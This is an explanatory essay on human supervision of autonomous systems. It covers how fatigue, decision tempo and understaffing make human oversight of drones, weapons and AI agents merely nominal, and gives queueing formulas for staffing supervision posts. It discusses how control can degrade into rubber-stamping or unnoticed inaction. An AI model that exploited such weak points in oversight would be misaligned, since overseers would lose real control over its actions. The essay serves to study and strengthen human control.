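# Human control of autonomous systems when the pace exhausts their supervisors

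## Tempo, fatigue and human control: the basic ideas

The human supervisor of an autonomous system watches a machine that acts largely by itself, and approves, corrects or stops what it does. Drone crews do this, as do people who oversee AI agents that write and run software. The machine can usually keep going for longer than its supervisor can stay alert, and it may make decisions faster than anyone can examine them. Operational tempo is the rate at which a system produces events that need a person's attention, and how long that rate lasts. The practical problem is to work out what tempo a given crew can sustain before its supervision becomes nominal.

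US defense planners once thought they had solved the endurance half of this problem. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". A manned aircraft has to return when its crew is exhausted, but a drone's crew sits on the ground, often in another country, and can hand the controls to a new crew while the drone keeps flying until it runs low on fuel. Eric Mathewson, an Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, considered it a strength of the ground station that he "can always have a fresh crew".

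The planners were right about aircraft, but their claim may not be true of supervision. A drone stays up as long as somebody is at the controls, while supervision depends on what that person notices and understands. The claim also depended on crews changing "on cycles based on optimum periods of sustained human performance and attention". That requires knowing how long the optimum period is and having enough crews to fill the cycle and return rested. The incoming crew has to pick up a situation it has not been watching. The system also has to run at a pace that a fully rested crew can keep up with in its first minute at the console.

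Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues (2006) quoted the planners' sentence within months in an Air Force report, *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, and objected to it on the most basic of these points. A review of the scientific literature had found too little research to set any duty limits for drone operators, so the optimum periods that the whole scheme depended on were unknown at the time.

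### In the loop and on the loop

Supervision comes in two basic arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

When a person is in the loop, the system acts only after that person approves. A bank's fraud software works this way when it holds a suspicious transfer until the customer confirms it, so the money doesn't move if the customer ignores the message. When a person is on the loop, the system acts unless that person stops it. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car speeds up and slows down by itself, and the driver watches and brakes if it gets something wrong. If the driver does nothing, the car keeps controlling its own speed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article about the war in Ukraine, adds a third arrangement, out of the loop, in which nobody authorizes, supervises or intervenes.

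This difference in the default matters a lot once people get tired. If a supervisor in the loop falls asleep, the system halts, work piles up and somebody comes to find out why, whereas nobody can see that a supervisor on the loop has fallen asleep until the system makes a mistake that the supervisor should have stopped. In-the-loop control can also fail, because a supervisor under pressure can keep things moving by approving everything, which looks like diligent work from the outside.

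A related distinction is between decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, and systems that act by themselves. A spell-checker that underlines a doubtful word is decision support, while autocorrect acts by itself when it replaces the word. Ukraine has fielded military examples of both, which The Cipher Brief describes. The Avengers platform analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people still validate the targets and decide where to spend scarce munitions. The Octopus interceptor drone detects and destroys Russian drones, and its designers did not require a person to approve each intercept.

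Decision support can be less safe than it sounds. Although nothing happens without a human decision, a person who accepts whatever the software recommends has given that decision away as much as if the software had acted alone. Being in the loop is therefore a weaker condition than meaningful human control, in which a person understands, can influence and can answer for what the system does.

The US military sets out its own terms in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose actions an operator can override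 but does not have to approve. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An article in Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The official labels may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

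The same machine can run with a human in the loop or on the loop. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the operator still decides whether to strike, according to an interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. So the arrangement is partly a choice, which a commander or manager can change when the workload changes.

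Approval can also cover a group. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the choice of individual tanks to the weapon. Just Security describes a case in which a drone swarm is sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the original approval still covers a search for each of them. Because one approval may cover many later acts, a count of approvals per hour can greatly understate how busy a post is.

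### Three kinds of tiredness

People use "fatigue" for several conditions that build up at different speeds and go away by different means.

Time on task is how long a person has worked at something without a break, and its effects show over minutes to hours. Someone watching a screen for a rare signal tends to get worse at spotting it the longer they watch, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. It can happen even to a person who slept well. It matters a lot for supervision because, as Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues point out, a drone operator's work consists mainly of passive monitoring, which means checking that the readings are normal and staying alert for a malfunction. The natural remedy is a break or a different task.

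Sleep debt is the shortfall that builds up when a person sleeps less than they need over several days. Only sleep can make up the shortfall, not a coffee break, so supervisors have to recover while off duty, when their employer has less control. A parent with a newborn, for example, may feel fine for the first hour of the working day and still be unfit to watch anything important.

Working against the body clock is another source of fatigue. The body runs on a cycle of about a day and prepares for sleep at night, even during a shift. Night workers therefore have to stay alert when their bodies are least ready for it, then sleep at a time when sleeping is hardest. Even someone with no sleep debt who is only ten minutes into a shift can struggle at four in the morning. Adjusting the timing of shifts and how often they change helps with this kind of fatigue.

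*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) lists the features of a work schedule that earlier researchers had tied to fatigue. These sort fairly neatly by the source of fatigue they affect. The length of a shift and the breaks within it affect time on task. The frequency of shifts and the recovery time between them affect sleep debt. Timing and regularity affect the strain on the body clock. The categories overlap (a night worker who cannot sleep by day soon has a sleep debt as well), but they show why a rule that only caps hours on duty leaves a lot out, including whether an eight-hour shift starts at nine in the morning or eleven at night.

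A "fresh" relief crew has not yet been at the console, but its members may arrive short of sleep, and they may start at midnight. Changing crews lets a drone fly for longer than one crew could stay on duty, but keeping it up around the clock means that somebody has to work nights. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues observe that long-endurance drones made shift work routine for the Air Force crews who fly them. Planners in 2005 had hoped that these crews would deploy less often and that their families would be under less strain, and later studies of Predator crews tested that hope.

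### Three limits: reaction, rate and duration

A fast pace can make human supervision fail in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. Later sections present measurements of all three. To distinguish them, suppose that one person supervises a fleet of delivery robots and needs thirty seconds to look at an alert, understand it and decide what to do.

The reaction limit applies when a single event leaves less time than a person needs to respond. Suppose a robot is two seconds away from hitting a cyclist and its supervisor needs thirty seconds to respond. The supervisor will be too late, even if rested, looking straight at the screen, and handling the only alert of the night. A second supervisor wouldn't help, because that person would also need thirty seconds. Somebody has to settle the decision beforehand, by giving the robot a rule to follow or by making it drive slowly enough that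 the two seconds become forty. The 2005 roadmap considers another example, attacking air defenses that appear without warning. Such a threat had to be neutralized within seconds of being detected, and the roadmap concludes that the mission needed either very quick human interaction or a high degree of autonomy.

The rate limit applies when each event allows enough time but too many arrive. Suppose every alert can safely wait five minutes, but 200 arrive each hour and each takes thirty seconds to understand. That is 100 minutes of work every hour. The supervisor can spend the full thirty seconds on each alert and let the queue grow, or keep up by spending only eighteen seconds on each, which is too little to understand it. Here a second supervisor does help, and so does software that merges duplicates or filters out trivial alerts. If the queue keeps growing, alerts use up their five minutes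 before anyone looks at them, so an unaddressed rate problem starts to produce failures that look like slow reactions.

Duration is the easiest limit to miss because a short trial will not reveal it. If the load falls to 60 alerts an hour, thirty-second checks fill half of each hour, and a supervisor copes comfortably on a Monday morning. After three weeks of twelve-hour shifts at that load, some of them at night, the same supervisor may take fifty seconds over each check or miss what they would have caught at the start. In military usage, sustained operations are those that continue day and night for days or longer, with too little time for full recovery. The remedies are rest, rotation and more crews, and duration is the only limit that the roadmap's crew changes address.

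The roadmap contains a good example of how the duration limit escapes notice. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that during the Iraq campaign, the Predator system kept four drones in the air at once for seven days before weather forced the first cancellation. That figure is impressive for the aircraft, but it doesn't show how well the people at the consoles were watching on the seventh day compared with the first.

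Military rules already recognize two of the three limits. An earlier version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 let human-supervised weapons select and engage non-human targets to defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The reaction limit applies to time-critical attacks and the rate limit to saturation attacks. The directive's provision does not mention tired crews, which seems right, because a commander should respond to exhaustion by relieving the crew. A commander with no relief crew may well be tempted to give the weapon more freedom instead, but exhaustion is a poor reason to do so.

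The limits also affect each other. A tired supervisor takes longer over each event, so a rate that was tolerable at the start of a week can be too high by the end, even if the system has not changed. A remedy for one limit can worsen another. Moving a supervisor from in the loop to on the loop removes the queue of approvals, but it turns an active job into a passive one, where long hours of watching do the most harm to attention.

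This is why designers should qualify the advice in The Cipher Brief to treat the limits of human cognition as "a hard design constraint, not a staffing problem". The advice is exactly right for the reaction limit, since adding people does not give anyone more time to react. It is half right for the rate limit, where better filtering and extra people both help. It is mostly wrong for the duration limit. A pace that people can bear for an hour but not for a week is a staffing problem, because they need others to relieve them so that they can sleep, however good the screen is.

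## Deciding what the supervisor must be able to do

How many people a supervision post needs depends on what the person on duty must be able to do. If they only have to press "approve", one exhausted person can do the job all night. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to set a higher standard, mostly in debates about weapons. They disagree about how much of the work must happen at the console, and few of them consider whether the supervisor has had enough sleep.

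### Control over each attack

Article 36, a British campaign group, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted people to control individual attacks, which is much more demanding than controlling a war. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explained to diplomats in Geneva what that would require. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control either. They seem to have been thinking of blind obedience to a computer, but the second premise applies equally to a badly tired operator.

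On this account, control starts with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. Someone must act in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

Fatigue makes supervisors worse at taking in information and acting on it in time. A tired supervisor may have an accurate picture on the screen and not take it in. If a check that used to take thirty seconds now takes fifty, the supervisor may approve an attack after the situation has changed, whereas Roff and Moyes want the user to start the system while the information is still relevant. Fatigue has little effect on accountability, because a log records who approved a strike as reliably at four in the morning as at noon. An organisation that judges its control by whether it can name that person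 will therefore miss the effects of fatigue.

Roff and Moyes sensibly allow for the limits of human reaction time. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene where people are too slow. They are much stricter about who has to decide on an attack. A senior commander's general orders do not count as control over it, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next until a human orders it to. But as they acknowledge, the law does not fix how large an attack may be or how long it may last, so an army could treat a whole afternoon of strikes as one attack and make a single decision.

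### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test that applies to driverless cars as much as to weapons. Its two conditions are tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A driverless car that slows down outside a school when children are nearby meets this condition even if nobody touches the brake. Tracing requires that an investigator can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

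Tiredness can break both tracking and tracing. Suppose a targeting system cannot tell a soldier from a farmer with a shovel and leaves that judgment to its supervisor. The supervisor is then part of what makes the system respond to the right reasons, so tracking stops when they doze off. Failures of tracing are harder to see. If a supervisor approves a strike in the eleventh hour of a shift without reading the file, the decision traces back to someone who did not understand what they were approving. The investigator then has to look further up the chain of command, maybe as far as the officer who wrote the roster.

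The theory permits this because the responsible person may be anywhere in the chain. It is therefore more useful for assigning responsibility afterwards than for helping a manager decide what tonight's crew must be able to do.

### Different weapons, different demands

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think it a mistake to look for one standard that fits every weapon. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

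1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person has to approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after the planning or activation stage.

Their default is one of the first two levels, and they rule out level 5. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Level 3 could be enough when people chose the target in advance and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour are reasons for more human control because they make a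 weapon harder to predict.

Exhaustion is easiest to hide at levels 3 and 4 of the scale, the in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements, where blanket approval or inaction can pass for supervision. At level 2, a person who has stopped thinking still has to choose something, and a strange choice may be noticed. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize part of this danger when they warn that ever faster weapons could reduce supervision at level 4 to a formality, "leaving only the illusion of meaningful human control".

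Their rules set conditions on the weapon, the mission and the place, but not on the state of the crew. A missile-defence battery whose supervisor has been awake for twenty hours satisfies the same rule as one whose supervisor has just slept. They also ask for training and for machines that can explain their choices, but neither helps much when the supervisor is that tired. The missing condition would be easy to write in the same form: if the crew has passed its duty limit, the battery loses its permission to run at level 4.

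### What fatigue damages first

The account that deals most directly with tiredness comes from outside the weapons debate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the purpose of supervising an AI system is to reduce risk, and identifies four conditions a person must meet to do so.

Someone who supervises a factory robot needs causal power, the ability to make a difference to what the robot does. A working stop button provides this. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a worker is in danger and that the button will help. They need self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and to keep their attention on the job. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which here means wanting to prevent the accident. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that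 designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues list severe sleep deprivation, drugs and seizures as reasons someone might lack self-control, along with a job so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. In their analysis, exhaustion makes it harder to maintain self-control and epistemic access, and can also harm intentions, but they do not list it as a threat to causal power.

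They give no order in which these things fail, but they remark that a person often needs self-control before having the knowledge or the power, so self-control seems likely to fail first. Someone who cannot hold their attention on a screen soon stops knowing what is on it. The wish to prevent an accident probably lasts longer, since most exhausted people still want to do their job properly. The stop button works throughout. Unfortunately, an inspector can test the button in a minute but will find it hard to see lapses of attention.

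When the pace is fast, a supervisor who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may lack epistemic access, because there is too little time to understand the situation. If the chance to override lasts only a split second, even a rested supervisor may lack the causal power to press the button in time.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and that several people can share this responsibility. So a supervisor who has lost self-control through lack of sleep is not fully responsible for what they miss, unless they stayed up by choice. A manager who knew about the roster and could have changed it may well be fully responsible. Putting an exhausted person at the console therefore does not even give an organisation someone who can fairly take all the blame.

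### Control over the whole life cycle

On a rival view, the last operator matters much less because people also control a weapon when they design it, test it, plan its mission and authorise its use. A tired operator would then be only one weak control among many strong ones. The Dutch government took a version of this position, arguing that commanders exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this the "wider loop".

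Leaving more decisions to designers and planners has advantages. They can take weeks over a decision, consult colleagues and sleep on it, while the operator may have thirty seconds. Where events move too fast for the operator to react, people can only decide in advance. Deciding in advance also asks less of operators, which matters if they are at risk of exhaustion.

Decisions made before a system is used can solve problems that an operator cannot overcome by being alert. For example, the original version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets and strike them by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had existing missiles modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

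Israel's Harpy NG shows the limits of planning. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy without further human action. A planner may correctly judge at launch that the only radars in the area are on uninhabited land, but six hours later the enemy may have moved one next to a school. Nobody could have known this during planning, and only someone who is watching at the time and can still intervene could notice the change and stop the strike.

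The useful question is therefore how much can change between the last human judgement and its effect. Very little changes in the few seconds a missile takes to reach a tank that somebody has identified, but a great deal can change in nine hours, which is one reason to limit where and how long a system may act. Similarly, a company can decide in advance that an AI agent may delete anything in a test folder, but it cannot know in advance whether a colleague will have put the only copy of the customer records there by the time the agent acts.

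The life-cycle view also gives its supporters a weaker argument than they need. Decisions about crew numbers, shift lengths and console design are made earlier too, and they largely determine whether the last operator is fit to notice the radar beside the school. If the plan relies on that operator, the planners have to make sure the operator is awake. Roff and Moyes want control before, during and after the use of a weapon, but they do not accept planning as a substitute for judgement during the attack. That seems right, except where nothing relevant can change between the planning and the attack, or where no human could react to the change.

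### What the law requires

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first edition in 2012, and the 2023 edition kept it. The directive also defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies that they need enough time but doesn't specify how much. Neither provision sets a workload or mentions fatigue, and "appropriate" could mean almost anything. President Trump has ordered a revision, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check which edition applies.

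Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions hours, workload or tiredness, although a regulator could reasonably argue that a supervisor who is falling asleep cannot oversee a system effectively.

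The Act does not cover purely military systems. It originally set Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company should check the date for its own system before assuming that the duty already applies.

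No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be binding.

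The negotiators will have a text to start from, because a UN group of experts agreed on a set of elements in September. Under the group's draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", train its operators, give them understandable interfaces and guard against automation bias. States should also limit the "duration" of operations, meaning how long the weapon acts by itself, not how long somebody has been watching it. Several of these provisions are related to fatigue, but the draft contains nothing about fatigue itself, or about operators' rest, their workload or the time they need to decide.

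Later changes did not obviously strengthen the elements. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The group instead settled on "control and human judgment", which Greece accepted, saying that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. A week after the adoption, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted to let each state decide the forms and methods of control. Turkey had already said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no new legal standard and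 does not require constant direct control. Given these positions, a treaty that requires rest for operators seems unlikely any time soon.

The group's description of an autonomous weapon may still affect many supervision posts. It covers any combination of components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that a literal reading could include sensors and analysis software that only might contribute to such an attack. Because the description depends on capability, it also seems to cover a weapon whose crew approves every shot, if the weapon can attack by itself.

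### A checklist for the post

Organisations therefore have to write their own standard, which an inspector should be able to check by watching the crew at work, preferably when the crew is likely to be tired. A post needs to meet all five of the following requirements, because even a perfect stop button is no use to a supervisor who does not notice the danger.

1. The supervisor has time to examine each case before it takes effect. An inspector can time a careful, rested colleague on a sample of cases and compare that with what the crew really does. If a proper check takes thirty seconds and the crew approves in five, the post fails.

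2. The supervisor has information that does not depend on the machine's recommendation, such as the raw video or a map of protected buildings. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's output first tend to notice whatever agrees with it. The inspector can hide the recommendation and see whether the supervisor can still reach a decision.

3. The supervisor is alert. The inspector should look at how much chance they had to sleep, how long they have been on watch and what time it is, and should measure how well they are responding instead of accepting their word that they feel fine.

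4. The supervisor can stop the system before it does serious harm. A drill should measure the whole interval, from the first sign of trouble on the screen until the system actually stops, because a quick button does not help if the supervisor needs a minute to find the right window.

5. The supervisor is free to refuse, which includes refusing to continue when too tired. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. That concerns how people felt and not how well they supervised, but it is a bad sign in someone whose job is to step in. Sterz and colleagues add that people may let a doubtful output pass if overriding it means filing a report. The inspector should find the refusals in the log and ask what happened to the people who made them. If there are ten thousand approvals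 and no refusals, somebody should be able to explain why.

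## Working out how much time each decision gets

If a proper check takes three minutes, a manager has to put enough people on watch for every case to get three minutes. The basic formula is short:

seconds per decision = people on watch × 3,600 × utilisation ÷ decisions per hour

Each person on watch has 3,600 seconds an hour, and utilisation is the share of that time spent working. The lone supervisor of the delivery robots, who faced 200 alerts an hour, had eighteen seconds for each when working without a pause. At 70% utilisation, the supervisor would have less than thirteen.

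A manager who is planning a post can turn the formula around and round the answer up:

people on watch = decisions per hour × seconds per decision ÷ (3,600 × utilisation)

The review time should come from the timing test in the checklist. Dividing the current crew's hours by its output makes an understaffed post look adequately staffed if the crew is already rushing. Utilisation should be set below 100%, even if idle supervisors look like waste.

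### Why a crew needs spare time

A crew with no spare time cannot keep up, because cases do not arrive evenly. In a quiet ten minutes the supervisor has nothing to review, and nobody can save those minutes for the busy spell that follows. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper about remote pilots, give the formulas for the simplest queue, in which one person handles cases that arrive at random. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is:

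review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

On average, there are utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) cases ahead of a new one, including the case under review. At 70% utilisation, that is two and a third cases. If each takes three minutes, the new case waits seven minutes for its review to start and is finished after ten.

| Utilisation | Average time to a decision, for a three-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
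| 70% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour |

Raising a supervisor's utilisation from 70% to 90% gets 29% more work done but makes the average case take three times as long. As utilisation approaches 100%, the average time grows without limit.

The formula also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the queue can grow to any length. Saephan and Sadler admit that few real jobs fit all these assumptions. Evenly spaced cases wait less than the table suggests and bunched ones wait longer, but waits still rise steeply near 100% whenever arrivals are irregular.

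### The evidence for 70%

The 70% figure comes from studies of people at work, not from the queue formula, and those studies support it less firmly than its popularity suggests.

The oldest is David Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, report that he found the average delay to a task rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. But Schmidt used a queueing model, and delays in a queue climb steeply as the person handling it gets busier, even if that person works perfectly. His result is a good reason to leave slack, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse.

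Better evidence comes from experiments by the engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that the same threshold appeared again in 2010, when operators used planning software to control several drones. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested 74 people and found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because of lapses in attention. These results agree, but they come from overlapping teams using similar simulations.

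In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues found that errors rose in a straight line as people got busier, with no threshold. They had 28 students prevent collisions in a simplified air traffic control game, with short breaks between bursts of work, and measured the share of time each student had been busy since the start of the latest break. On the fitted line, the chance of an error was about 28% when students had been busy a third of the time, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. If real supervision works like this, 70% is a compromise between cost and mistakes, and the target should be lower where mistakes are very serious.

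There may also be a lower limit on how busy operators should be. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which performance fell when operators were busy less than 40% of the time, so the target range is 40% to 70%. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, is less sure about the lower limit. In a long, dull drone simulation, participants were distracted most of the time and gave themselves more to do than the task required, but they did not necessarily perform worse.

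A 70% ceiling is reasonable for planning, but I would not treat it as a universal limit. The game Lee and colleagues used ran for at most twenty minutes at a time, so a crew in the tenth hour of a night shift may well need more slack than the results suggest.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

People who run drones or robots often ask how many vehicles one person can handle. The usual formula is called fan-out:

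fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to restore it. If a robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out, or the number of such robots one supervisor can handle, is six.

That answer is too optimistic. Six robots at two minutes each fill the twelve-minute cycle, so the supervisor is 100% busy. At 70% utilisation, the same person can manage only four. The formula also leaves out the time robots spend waiting when several need help at once or when the supervisor doesn't notice a problem immediately.

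*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each robot waits two minutes before getting two minutes of help, fan-out falls from six to three and a half.

In one experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, but waits because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. Including all the waiting cut the predicted number of drones that one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within thirty seconds.

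Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was not busy with anything else. Most of the lost time therefore came when operators appeared to have nothing to do. A manager who measured utilisation from mouse clicks would have mistaken this inattention for spare capacity. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the risk of making this mistake seems real.

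Fan-out also assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, and that one average describes the whole shift. *Dynamic Operator Overload* replaces that average with a prediction that changes from moment to moment, based partly on where the operator is looking.

It is often better to count events instead of vehicles. A NASA working group has suggested that a remote pilot's workload depends on how many exceptions need a human, and not on the number of aircraft as such. Saephan and Sadler took one kind of event, the radio calls that a pilot makes to air traffic control on behalf of several air taxis. They measured how long calls took in a simulator, then estimated how busy the pilot would be:

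| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait before a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait almost ten times as long. These figures are a best case, because they include only radio calls and no time for switching between aircraft. The real pilots in the simulator rated their workload close to the top of the scale when they had twelve aircraft.

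### A thousand targeting decisions an hour

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps offers a harder test of the formula. It helped develop the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that flags possible targets in satellite and drone images and sends them for approval. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour.

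If 20 people made all 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or about 50 seconds at 70% utilisation. At that utilisation, reviewing each decision for ten minutes would require about 238 people on watch, and each extra minute of review would add about 24 more.

CSET does not say that the 20 people would make all the decisions, so nobody should quote 50 seconds as the Army's plan. The goal also counts decisions to dismiss a target, not only decisions to choose one. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions were obvious dismissals that took ten seconds each, the same 20 people would have almost seven minutes for each of the other 100. Whether the goal is reckless or sensible depends on the share of obvious dismissals, which the report does not give.

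Newer figures are larger but just as hard to interpret. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that the US used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about 14 an hour. That figure counts strikes rather than reviews. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the first day's strikes drew on a long-standing target list, so much of the review may have happened long before the strikes.

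Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have put Maven Smart System's potential at 5,000 targets a day, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* attributes a fivefold gain in targeting speed to an unnamed official at the same agency, so the 5,000 looks like an estimate of capacity. If the targets arrived evenly through the day, giving each one ten minutes would take about 35 people on watch at all times. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports more than 100,000 users, but most of them may never review a target.

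None of these figures shows how many people examined each target or for how long. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but an outsider cannot judge how meaningful that assurance is without this information.

### Staffing an invented post

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agents look after its servers day and night for a month and ask a person before doing anything risky. They raise 60 alerts an hour, and each takes three minutes to check carefully.

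That makes 180 minutes of work every hour, which is 3 people's full time. Dividing 3 by 0.7 gives 4.3, so the post needs 5 people on watch, each busy 60% of the time. With 4 people it would be 75%, and with 3 the queue would keep growing. The company has to employ many more than 5, because people sleep and take days off.

The five should share one queue. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary as in the simple formula, an alert waits 21 seconds on average before somebody picks it up. If each person instead had a separate queue with a fifth of the alerts, the average wait would be four and a half minutes, because one person might have a backlog while a colleague had nothing to do. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) similarly compares one pooled team of remote supervisors for driverless cars in three counties with a separate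 team for each county.

All this assumes that an alert can wait. Some cannot, such as a call for help from a driverless car that is about to merge onto a highway. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives the share of such cars that need a supervisor and find nobody free:

share missed = (aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of supervisors and a is the workload, measured in people's full time. If the alerts at the invented post could not wait at all, a would be 3, and a crew of 5 would miss 11% of them. To miss fewer than 1%, the company would need 8 people, who would be busy only 37% of the time, below the 40% floor that Saephan and Sadler cite. A company whose alerts cannot wait therefore has to choose between missing some and paying people to be mostly idle, which causes its own problems. It may do better to redesign the system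 so that its alerts can wait.

### What the average hides

Alerts that average 60 an hour rarely arrive at a steady one a minute. Suppose a network failure sets off 30 of an hour's 60 alerts at once. Five people who take three minutes per alert need 18 minutes to clear them, even if nothing else arrives, and the last alerts wait 15 minutes before anyone opens them.

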